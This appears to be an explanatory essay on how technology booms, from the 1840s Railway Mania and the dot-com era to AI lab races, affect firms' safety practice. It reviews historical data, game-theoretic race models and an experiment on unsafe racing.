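# How booms in new technology markets affect safety practice

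## What a technology boom is and what counts as safety practice

A technology boom is a period of a few years in which a new technology attracts many firms and a large amount of capital. British railways had one in the 1840s, and American internet companies had one between about 1995 and 2001. A boom usually ends with investment collapsing and many firms closing or merging, while the technology stays in use. Economists and historians have written a great deal about how booms affect investors, but the effect on safety is less clear. Firms in a hurry may skip tests, but many firms trying different designs may also find the safer one sooner.

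### Froth

*Froth* is the state of a market at the height of such a boom: many new entrants, easily raised money, rushed products and a high expected rate of failure. The definition uses the expected rate because a manager decides how much testing to pay for before knowing whether the firm will survive. The manager's guess about survival therefore affects safety more directly than the actual failure rate does.

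A close race between a few leaders differs from froth, which involves a crowd of new firms. Two or three rich firms can watch one another, each has assets and a reputation to lose, and none expects to disappear within the year. Agarwal and Gort (1996) divide the life of a product market into five stages by net entry, the change in the number of firms. In the first stage there are at most several sellers, who may compete hard but don't yet face a crowd of newcomers. A close race and froth can also occur together. In 1845 an established British railway company faced a handful of old rivals and hundreds of newly proposed lines.

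Ordinary competition in a mature market also produces price cuts and bankruptcies, but makers there know roughly what the product costs and buyers know how it tends to fail. In a boom, companies may be guessing even about where their income will come from. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006) found in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* that the average internet start-up in their sample planned on two kinds of revenue, and that some listed six.

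A rise in share prices is not enough to make a technology boom. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch give the example of the Radio Corporation of America, whose shares cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. RCA was the leading radio manufacturer, and the thirteenfold rise in its share price did not in itself add any new radio makers. They described bubbles to Maryland Today, their university's news site, as "episodes in which investors drive up prices and get fooled". This defines bubbles only by prices. They compared 88 technologies over 150 years and concluded that a major innovation can produce a bubble but does not have to.

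High share prices encourage a rush of activity because they let newcomers raise money cheaply, but prices and activity can peak at quite different times. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, dates the peak of British railway shares to July 1845 and the peak of construction spending to 1847. Most of the construction, and any haste in it, happened while prices were falling.

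### Four measures of safety

*Safety practice* means what firms do to prevent harm: design, testing, disclosure, repair, incident reporting and following standards. Outsiders seldom see this conduct directly, so they have to rely on four measures, which can move in different directions.

Safety spending is hard to interpret because a firm may spend more and waste the money, or spend less because it has found a cheaper brake. Harm per use is the risk to a customer each time they use the product, measured for example as injuries per trip. Total harm is that rate multiplied by the number of uses. Published evidence of care, such as test results, incident reports and audits, depends on a firm's willingness to publish as well as on its care. A firm that starts to count its accidents honestly will look worse than a rival that does not count them.

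Published evidence is also easy to buy in a boom. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) describes a paid notice that a promoter wrote about his own line. The *Railway Record*, the most reputable railway paper of the mid-1840s, printed it as if it came from the staff. This came out in court because the editor sued for his fee of twelve and a half pounds. The notice concerned shares, not safety, but it is a reason to be wary of favourable publicity from boom years.

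A small calculation shows how far the measures can diverge. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain*, report that the number of British railway passengers grew by 180% during the 1840s. Take that growth rate and apply it to an imaginary railway, with invented figures for injuries and spending:

| | Before the boom | After the boom |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1,000,000 | 2,800,000 |
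| Injuries per 100,000 trips | 10 | 6 |
| Total injuries | 100 | 168 |
| Spending on safety | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Spending per 1,000 trips | £50 | £36 |

Each trip is 40% safer, but 68 more people are hurt. The railway has doubled its safety budget but spends less on safety per passenger. In general, if use grows by a fraction *g*, total harm falls only when harm per use falls by more than *g*/(1 + *g*). With growth of 180%, that threshold is 1.8/2.8, or about 64%.

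Whether the railway's 68 extra injuries mean that more travellers were hurt overall depends on what the new passengers would otherwise have done. Odlyzko notes that rail travel in the 1840s was far safer than travel by stage-coach. Suppose that coach travel caused 20 injuries per 100,000 journeys and that all 1.8 million additional rail trips replaced coach journeys. Those coach journeys would have caused 360 injuries, so the total across both kinds of transport falls from 460 to 168. If the additional trips are all new journeys, the total rises from 100 to 168. Real booms include both kinds of trip. A claim that a boom "improved safety" means little unless it specifies which measure improved and compared with what alternative.

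### The Railway Mania

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, controlled by just over 40 companies. A new line needed an act of Parliament, mainly because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. The yearly authorisations are therefore a good record of what promoters seriously meant to build. By Odlyzko's figures, Parliament authorised 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The total dropped to 1,354 miles in 1847 and to eight in 1850. Campbell and Turner put the number of new railways projected in the autumn of 1845 at 1,263. About 800 schemes reached the government by the deadline at the end of November.

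Companies built a good part of the railway they had promised. Odlyzko says that about 60% of almost 12,000 miles existed by 1852, but the 12,000 seems to include the 2,000 miles already open in 1843. Without those miles, the share is a little over half.

Railway shareholders lost heavily. The best-known index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, and Campbell and Turner found that dividends fell from 7.0% of the capital invested in 1847 to 2.7% in 1850. Odlyzko argues that the main cause of the losses was over-expansion based on bad forecasts. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, and revenues were 30 to 40% lower. The East Anglian Railway, one of the worse cases, had promised to build for £8,786 a mile and spent £18,342. Popular accounts blame fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who falsified accounts and stole from his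 shareholders, but Odlyzko argues that fraud only hid the losses for a while.

### The dot-com boom

In the late 1990s the newcomers were companies that sold goods and services over the internet. Much of their money came from venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young firms. Fortune reported in 1999 that one such fund, Accel Partners, had received some 10,000 business plans the year before, or 40 every business day. A partner at another fund estimated that the number of e-commerce plans had grown twentyfold in a year. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, venture funds backed about 50 internet firms a quarter until mid-1998 and 490 in the first quarter of 2000.

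A strategy that its followers called "Get Big Fast" drove much of this. They believed that the first firm to release would gain a strong and lasting advantage in customers or position, known as a first-mover advantage, and they were willing to lose money to get it. Goldfarb and Kirsch quote the head of the toy shop eToys.com as saying in February 2000 that the company was "losing money fast on purpose, to build our brand". The stock market then valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us.

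The collapse came within weeks. The Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, fell from a peak of 5,132 on 10 March 2000 to 1,185 in September 2002. New commitments to internet venture funds dropped from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. The number of internet companies selling shares to the public for the first time went from 44 in the third quarter of 1999 to zero in the last quarter of 2000.

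Before the crash, people in the industry already expected many firms to fail, which is the last element of froth. Goldfarb and colleagues cite press interviews from November 1999 in which the head of Pets.com predicted that shoppers would "leave a lot of businesses behind" that Christmas, and a venture capitalist asked why anyone would bother with the third-placed firm in a market.

### Do most firms fail?

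The 2007 study by Goldfarb and colleagues in the *Journal of Financial Economics* is also the best test, for the dot-com years, of the common claim that most firms in a boom fail. It followed 1,142 proposals sent to a single venture fund in the north-eastern United States. Goldfarb and colleagues excluded 212 whose promoters never got as far as a website with something to sell, along with businesses that did not depend on the internet and a few incomplete records. Of the remaining 788 firms, 48% survived through 2004.

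The survival rate depends on which firms are counted. Including the internet proposals that never reached the market lowers it to about 38%. The survivors also include 57 firms that other companies bought before any bankruptcy. Without them, about 40% of the entrants were still independent. However, the sample probably contains too many weak start-ups, which would make survival look worse than it was.

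Dot-com firms closed at an average rate of 14% a year from 2000 to 2004, which was not high for a young industry. American car makers left their industry at 15% a year between 1900 and 1909, and television makers at 15% in the early 1950s. Tyre makers left at 10% a year between 1905 and 1920, then at 30% in 1921. Penicillin producers left at only about 6%. In established manufacturing, roughly two-thirds of entrants survive for five years, compared with a little over half of the dot-com firms.

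Other counts differ mostly because they cover other firms and shorter periods. Rovenpoor cites figures from Webmergers.com, which recorded 762 failures of internet companies in 2000 and 2001, between 7 and 10% of all such companies. Datamation, a technology news outlet, reported soon after the crash that 22% of the start-ups first financed in 1999 had already closed, compared with an average of 15% for those first financed from 1992 to 1998. This suggests that money raised at the peak went to weaker firms. "About half of entrants failed within five years" is a better premise than "most failed", and none of these figures suggests that nearly all did.

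Goldfarb and colleagues even argue that too few firms entered, because would-be founders believed that first movers had already taken the market. They concede that their only empirical evidence is the high survival rate of firms. If they are right, too few firms can enter a market even when money is plentiful, and a boom can be less speculative than its share prices suggest.

Failure also means different things for a product, a firm and an investor. In the dot-com study, a company survived if its original service was still on offer, either from the same company or from its buyer. This is closer to measuring whether the product survived than whether the firm did. Investors fared much worse than products. Among the 138 firms that had raised at least $3 million, 69 had closed, 17 had paid out through a sale or a share offering, and 52 were still operating privately. The closed and paid-out firms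 together returned minus 44.5% a year. The railways are a more extreme case, since shareholders lost most of their money on lines that went on carrying more passengers every year. An investor's loss doesn't injure users directly, but it matters for safety when it leaves a firm without money for repairs or a product in use with nobody to support it.

### Why froth might degrade safety, or improve it

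The pessimistic hypothesis rests on haste and thin finances. Parnell, a contemporary critic of fast trains quoted by Odlyzko, thought that running trains more slowly would have avoided nearly all risk of accidents. But he admitted that the railway companies would probably not have found subscribers without the "raging passion for excessive speed", so on his account investors were paying for the feature that made the trains dangerous.

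Campbell and Turner found that passenger receipts grew by 109% in the 1840s while passenger numbers grew by 180%, so the companies took about a quarter less from each passenger. Average profit per mile on the established lines fell from £1,811 to £1,231. Campbell and Turner compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each expanded because its rivals would, although all might have done better if none had. Their evidence concerns track rather than brakes, and a railway with less money per passenger could still have protected its safety budget. Whether firms do so is a separate empirical question.

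The optimistic hypothesis is that a boom puts more designs on trial, which should give more chances to find a safe one. Miller (2003), in *railway.com*, a book from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, argues that bubbles pack a lot of trial and error into a short time, and that consumers gain from it even when investors lose. Miller prefers private to public funding of such experiments because investors choose to risk their money, while taxpayers are forced to contribute. But a bystander injured by a bad design did not choose the risk either, so the argument covers physical harm less well than lost money.

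Competition for trust could also help, if customers can see which firm has the better safety record and care about that more than about price. In their model of railway competition, Campbell and Turner assume, rather than show, that safety was probably a secondary consideration for passengers choosing between routes. The fierce fare wars of the period are consistent with this assumption.

Finally, a crowded market may create pressure for common rules, either from governments, as with later railway safety laws, or from the firms themselves. Miller's book describes how British railway companies arranged through-ticketing and standard clock time without government direction. Each company gained from those arrangements as soon as it joined. With a safety rule, the firm that follows it often bears the expense while somebody else benefits, so agreement is harder to reach and easier to break.

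## How racing changes spending on safety: the economic models

The railway companies' prisoner's dilemma can also arise over safety. In a *race to the bottom*, each firm cuts safety because its rivals do or might, and all end up with less safety than they would choose together. Economists study such races with game theory. They specify each firm's options and what it earns under every combination of the firms' choices, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own choice. Most of these models concern a few developers of advanced AI and a catastrophe that would ruin them all, a situation quite different from a boom in railways or web shops.

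### The first AI race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals and ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

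Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in those cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* equal teams, that cost is ε/*n*. The two balance at

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and four teams choose a quarter, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The reward for cutting corners is the same in a large field as in a small one, but a team in a large field probably won't win at its present pace, and so has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. Safety improves when the teams are less hostile, and also when μ is large, because skill then decides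 more of the race.

Knowing rivals' progress raises the risk of disaster in many versions of this race. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2. If nobody knows any capabilities, the formula gives full safety and no risk. If each team knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, and if everyone knows everything it is 42%. With full knowledge, the leading team can set its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, so it takes hardly any care when a rival is just behind. Extra teams tend to shrink that lead, since the average gap between the best and second-best of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1).

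Adding teams can also reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. If skill matters enough, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to a little over 1%.

The finding about information depends on an extreme assumption, that the team with the slightly higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race in which luck also affects who wins. Rivals who learn about one another may then find that they are close and race harder, or that they are far apart and compete less. Openness is most dangerous where a small lead decides the outcome. In a young consumer market, a slightly better product often loses to one with better distribution, so small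 leads are probably less decisive.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's product can do harm. In a boom, customers use dozens of products that will lose the race, and each can injure someone before its maker closes.

### The same money among more firms

A boom brings in both firms and money, which can have different effects. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates these effects. In its model, firms pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. As a result, AGI arrives sooner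 and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

They also find that each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but firms keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

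Giving every firm more money always makes the technology arrive sooner. Below the critical number of firms, the extra money can also pay for better safety, but above it, the money makes catastrophe more likely. If the same pattern holds for ordinary products, easily raised capital should do the most damage when many firms are entering the market at the same time, as they were in 1845 and 1999.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can produce any desired level of safety, because that developer can both win and be careful. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result for full knowledge, in which the size of the lead determined the leader's safety. A market with forty firms and one clear leader may therefore be safer than one with two evenly matched firms, at least for the leader's own product.

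### How many labs, and how much haste

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows most precisely how the number of firms affects each firm's decisions. The firms are AI labs developing the most capable models. In the main case, each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how much of the rest to use for making its models more capable. Carelessness in this model means moving too fast, because a slower lab gives safety research more time to build up before its models become dangerous.

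A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize Π, such as market leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by *e*^κ, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. With κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Labs discount the future at a rate *r* of 0.25% a month.

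Gan then asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. This amount, *V*, is the reduction in the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the whole period of development. The calculation for one of *N* identical labs goes as follows.

1. If every lab waited a month, the industry's danger would fall by *V*. Each lab produces 1/*N* of the danger, so one lab's delay removes only *V*/*N*.
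2. By arriving a month sooner, the lab gets its money a month earlier, which is worth *r*.
3. Arriving a month sooner also raises its chance of the prize, which is 1/*N* to begin with, by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying this by Π, and dividing by the lab's whole expected stake of Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional gain of κ(*N* − 1)Π/[*N*(Π + *NB*)].
4. The lab is indifferent when *V*/*N* equals the sum of the two gains. Multiplying everything by *N* gives

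*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*).

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. A racing lab slows down only if a month's delay would remove at least that much danger. If the labs could agree on a common pace, one of them would win the prize at any pace, and they would take all the danger into account, so their hurdle would be just *r*.

With a prize three times the value of each business (Π = 3*B*), the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Of the three-lab hurdle, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from each lab ignoring the danger it imposes on the other two, and 7.5 from the contest over the prize. The three-lab hurdle is 33 times the hurdle under a common pace. Two labs devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50% and four devote 95%, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53%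 with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

These probabilities are illustrative, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Gan took the 75% starting probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would devote exactly half their computing power to research. With a starting probability of 25%, the three-lab hurdle drops to 1.7%. The share attributed to the contest also varies with the starting probability and with the order in which Gan removes the causes.

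#### Why a crowd can race less hard

The formula above depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are. Each lab is therefore responsible for a quarter of the danger if there are four labs and a tenth if there are ten. This may suit a case where the same work is divided among more labs, but a new entrant with its own product usually adds a new source of danger without reducing the danger from existing products.

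Gan's alternative therefore fixes the danger per lab at the level it has with three labs. The hurdle becomes

*V* = 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)Π/(Π + *NB*).

| Number of labs | Hurdle if the industry's total danger is fixed | Hurdle if each lab's danger is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 5.4% |

In the right-hand column, the pressure peaks at three labs because it depends on two quantities that move in opposite directions as labs are added. The first, 1 − 1/*N*, is the chance that another lab will win the prize, and so the chance that a lab can hope to take from its rivals. It rises from one half with two labs to two-thirds with three, then more slowly towards 1. The second, Π/(Π + *NB*), is the prize as a share of everything at stake in the industry. It falls from 60% with two labs to 50% with three and 23% with ten, because each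 new lab adds its own business to the total. A lab in a field of ten expects only 0.3*B* from the prize and has a business worth *B* to lose, so racing has less appeal.

The industry doesn't become safer just because each lab slows down. Going from three labs to four adds a third more sources of danger, so total danger falls only if each lab's own danger falls by more than a quarter. Since the hurdle moves only from 8.3% to 8.0%, each lab slows too little to offset the danger the fourth adds. Gan found that total risk rose from one lab to five in every calibrated case, but these numerical results don't show what would happen with ten.

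More entrants calm the race only if they also have something to lose. Suppose *B* is close to zero, as it might be for a start-up whose only asset is its chance of winning. The last fraction in the formula is then always 1, and the hurdle rises with every entrant, from 15.8% for three firms to 21% for ten. A typical froth entrant is closer to this case than to Gan's established lab, although having few assets also matters for other reasons, including the limits of liability.

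#### Restraint by one firm, and safety spending for all

If one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the pace that all three would choose jointly, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement from a rule binding all three. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals slow down when one firm convincingly commits to more safety. In both models, one firm's restraint can spread to its rivals, but the effect is weak in Gan's.

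Gan also tried raising every lab's safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power. The labs responded by racing faster, as far as their remaining computing power allowed, and the risk fell from 75% to 54%. When the labs kept to a common pace, the same spending reduced the risk to 4%. A rise in safety budgets during a boom is therefore poor evidence that risk is falling if firms use the extra protection to go faster.

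### Releasing early and waiting for a rival to try

Firms in a boom also decide when a product is ready, and a model of this decision does not need to include a catastrophe. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately and release it in the next period. Each firm's product is unsafe with probability λ, and releasing an unsafe product costs the firm *L* in liability. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period if the firm has the market to itself. Release reveals whether a product is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one. The first-mover advantage is that a firm that releases first keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, if the other enters later.

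Suppose private tests always find the fault. Releasing today then teaches the firms nothing that a test wouldn't. If the expected profit from releasing an untested product is negative, the two would earn most together by waiting. Each still has a reason to go early, because it would take a larger share of the later market. Choi and colleagues write the value of getting in ahead as

δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½),

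where δ is the weight of the second period and ρ is the correlation between the two products' risks, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe).

In an invented example, λ is 20%, *L* is 5 and δ is 1. Releasing an untested product then has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If the first firm to enter keeps 60% of the market, getting ahead is worth at most 0.08, which is less than the expected loss, so both firms wait. If it keeps 80% and both products use the same technology (ρ = 1), getting ahead is worth 0.24. That exceeds the expected loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does.

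With the same 80% share but independent risks, getting ahead is worth 0.19, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that expects its rival to wait gains nothing by releasing early. If it expects its rival to release early, it gains nothing by waiting, since two firms that enter together split the market and each bears only half of the loss. Both firms would prefer that they both wait, but each will do so only if it believes the other will. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

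Correlation between the safety of rival products matters because a lead is worth most when the rival's product also turns out to be safe. If the rival's product is unsafe, it leaves the market and the other firm doesn't need a lead. When both firms build on the same technology, their products are usually either both safe or both unsafe, so a firm with a safe product can expect to face a serious competitor later. A boom in which most newcomers use the same few components would therefore put more pressure on firms to release early than a boom of unrelated designs.

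The same correlation can cause too much delay when private tests are poor. If any hidden fault would affect both products, one firm's release shows the other whether its own product is safe, so each would like the other to go first and take the risk. Sometimes only one firm releases, or neither does, even though both would earn more if both released at once. In Choi and colleagues' model, as the probability of an unsafe product rises, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, until the risk is so high that nobody would want to release in the first period.

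Even if liability makes firms' joint interests match society's, the problem remains because each firm still wants to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues suggest weakening first-mover advantages and making firms' technologies less alike, although they doubt governments can do much about either.

Firms act on the advantage they expect from releasing early, even if it doesn't exist. By Choi and colleagues' reasoning, firms that followed the "Get Big Fast" strategy would have released early even if they were wrong about the advantage. In AI, firms expect an advantage partly because customers' data can improve a model and attract more customers, and partly because switching products is inconvenient. Choi and colleagues mention research suggesting that the data advantage can be weak where the improvement from more data soon levels off. If firms overestimate this advantage, correcting their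 belief would make them rush less, without any change to the law.

### When two firms hold back

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms get one chance to release early. Firms that watch each other for years can respond to what a rival has done, which can support restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continually choose how fast to improve their products, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than full speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh call it *pacing* when the firms stay level with safety knowledge.

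A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, so if both firms move at full speed, each firm's profits grow at α − β. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant rate λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety, and the outcome depends on two cutoffs.

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. The extra growth from moving together at full speed is worth more to them than the risk costs, so they would race even if they could agree on a common pace.
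- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing in the interior of this range, but neither can get there by slowing down alone if the other will race regardless.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety knowledge advancing at rate *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 disasters per unit of time. If *g* rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. Patience also helps when the danger grows with the leader's lead. A manager who expects the firm to close within two years has little reason to be patient.

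Restraint also depends on seeing what the rival is doing. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, it can build up a lead before the other responds. Pacing in the middle range then survives only if the delay between internal progress and release is short enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing about rivals increased the danger, because teams choose their safety once and a team that finds a rival close behind can only cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so each can use this knowledge to make its own restraint conditional on the other's.

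An overheated market does not meet most of these conditions. It has many firms, some of them unknown until they launch, and many do not expect to last long enough to benefit from restraint. The most important condition is that the harm be large and shared across firms. Fudenberg and Koh find that low risk leads to racing, and an ordinary defect in one firm's product does not put its competitors out of business.

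### From catastrophe to ordinary defects

Most harm from new products is much smaller than the disasters in these models. A faulty payment page loses a customer's money, or a bad brake injures passengers on one line. Rivals don't suffer from such an accident and may even gain the firm's customers, so it can hurt the careless firm more than the others. But the harm may also fall wholly on people outside the firm who have no way to make it pay, whereas the lab in Gan's model bears a share of the catastrophe it helps to cause.

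*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the smaller kind of error. It considers several firms that use the same AI model in their products. For example, travel agencies might use it for chatbots that answer questions about cancelled bookings. A bad answer costs the agency money through a damaged reputation or a penalty. Both the agencies and the company that supplies the model can pay for further safety training. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit.

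The reason is that a firm with fewer costly accidents can sell more and take customers from its rivals. In an example that leaves out what firms pay for the AI model, two firms sell similar but not identical products. With invented costs, Tsoy's formulas give each firm an initial profit of 400. If one firm's safety work lowers its cost per sale, including accidents, from 0.50 to 0.40, its profit rises to 642 and its rival's falls to 348. The firm gains 242 while the two together gain only 190, so it would pay more for the improvement than the industry as a whole would. In Gan's race, taking customers from rivals led to haste, but here it leads to more spending on safety because each firm already pays for its own accidents.

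The supplier of the AI model may still spend too little on safety, because a safer model benefits every agency but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. This suggests that a boom might produce agencies that are careful about safety but rely on models whose suppliers have invested too little in it.

Tsoy's result does not extend to harm that costs the firm nothing. Such harm is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images of people who did not consent to them. The victims are not customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. According to the report, firms that delay a release for more testing also risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. For these harms, a firm in an ordinary market has even less reason to take care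 than a firm in the catastrophe models.

### Customers who can leave

*Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) shows how competition can keep firms careful when the harm falls on customers, who can switch to a rival. In the model, some firms are able to take care over quality and others are not, and customers see only how the product turns out, which depends partly on luck. If a firm has no competitors, its reason to take care fades once a long run of good results has convinced customers that it is one of the capable firms, because a single bad result then hardly changes their minds.

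When firms compete, a disappointed customer can move to one whose record has no such failure. The threat of losing customers keeps capable firms working hard however good their reputation is. But careful firms that have bad luck lose customers too, and some go out of business. High turnover among firms can therefore be a sign that customers are punishing poor quality. For this to work, customers must be able to see the failures, and in a new market full of firms without a record, they have little to compare.

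Older work finds that sellers need future profits to protect if they are to maintain quality, and competition may take those profits away. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider a seller that could secretly lower quality, save money on the next sale and then lose its customers. The seller will stay honest only if the future profit from keeping them exceeds the one-time saving. The price must therefore stay above the cost of making a good product. If a price war drives the price down to that cost, the seller has no future profit to lose by cheating.

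Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains how the profit margin on good products can survive free entry. A new firm has no reputation, so customers pay it only what they would pay for a poor product. It has to sell good products at a loss until customers learn that they are good, and the later margin is its return on that loss. In this model, the dot-com losses look somewhat more reasonable. The deliberate losses at eToys resembled Shapiro's introductory period, and a firm that has sunk money into a brand can have a reason to behave well later, but only if it expects to last long enough to collect the return.

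The risk of failure raises the profit margin a firm needs to make care worthwhile. Suppose a careful product costs £100 a year per customer to supply and a careless one costs £80. Customers discover carelessness after a year and leave. At an interest rate of 5%, a firm that is certain to survive needs a margin of £1 a year per customer, because £1 a year for ever is worth the £20 it could save once by being careless. If firms close at the dot-com rate of 14% a year, the necessary margin rises to £4.42, because the firm may not survive to earn the later payments. Railway companies' takings per passenger, by contrast, were falling in the 1840s.

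How quickly customers discover carelessness matters even more. If they take five years to notice, a firm certain to survive needs a margin of £5.53. A firm with a 14% yearly chance of closing needs about £34, well over the £20 a year it saves by being careless, and few firms could charge that with new competitors arriving every month. Customers notice a slow website on their first visit, so concern for its reputation can push a firm to fix it even in a boom. But if a weakness leaks customers' details once in several years, or a brake fails once in 100,000 trips, the firm that sold the product may have closed before customers find out.

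## What studies of competition and safety have measured

The race models rest on the assumption that people take more risks when a rival might beat them to a prize. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in online games, protein laboratories, car-testing stations, hospitals, railways and nuclear plants, and their results conflict. The results depend largely on what the competitors competed on.

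### Racing for a prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online game in pairs. Each player ran a company developing a technology, and in every round both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe work. Safe work moved a company forward one step, and unsafe work moved it one and a half. Unsafe work also earned more points immediately. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 points while safe work earned 1, and against an unsafe rival, it earned 2 while safe work earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or each company won 50 if they were level.

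At the end, a company that won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe work, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before running the experiment, and the data supported none of them. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their taste for gambling, measured in a separate task before the race, did not predict how often they chose unsafe work.

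The payoffs help explain why the size of the risk mattered so little. The table shows the points a player could expect from a nine-round race if both players made the same choice every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

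At a risk of either 60% or 90%, the better of these two plans is whichever one the rival chooses, safe or unsafe. The higher risk reduces the benefit of unsafe work, but matching the rival is still better. The two firms in Choi and colleagues' model faced the same problem when each had to guess whether the other would release early.

Players tended to match their rivals. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen safe work, the odds of choosing unsafe work next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe work as if the rival had chosen safe work. The finding is exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it after seeing the data, but it held up in every version of their analysis.

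The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title. When both players had last chosen safe work, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This estimate was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen unsafe work against a safe rival, the estimates imply that a lead slightly raised the odds of choosing unsafe work again.

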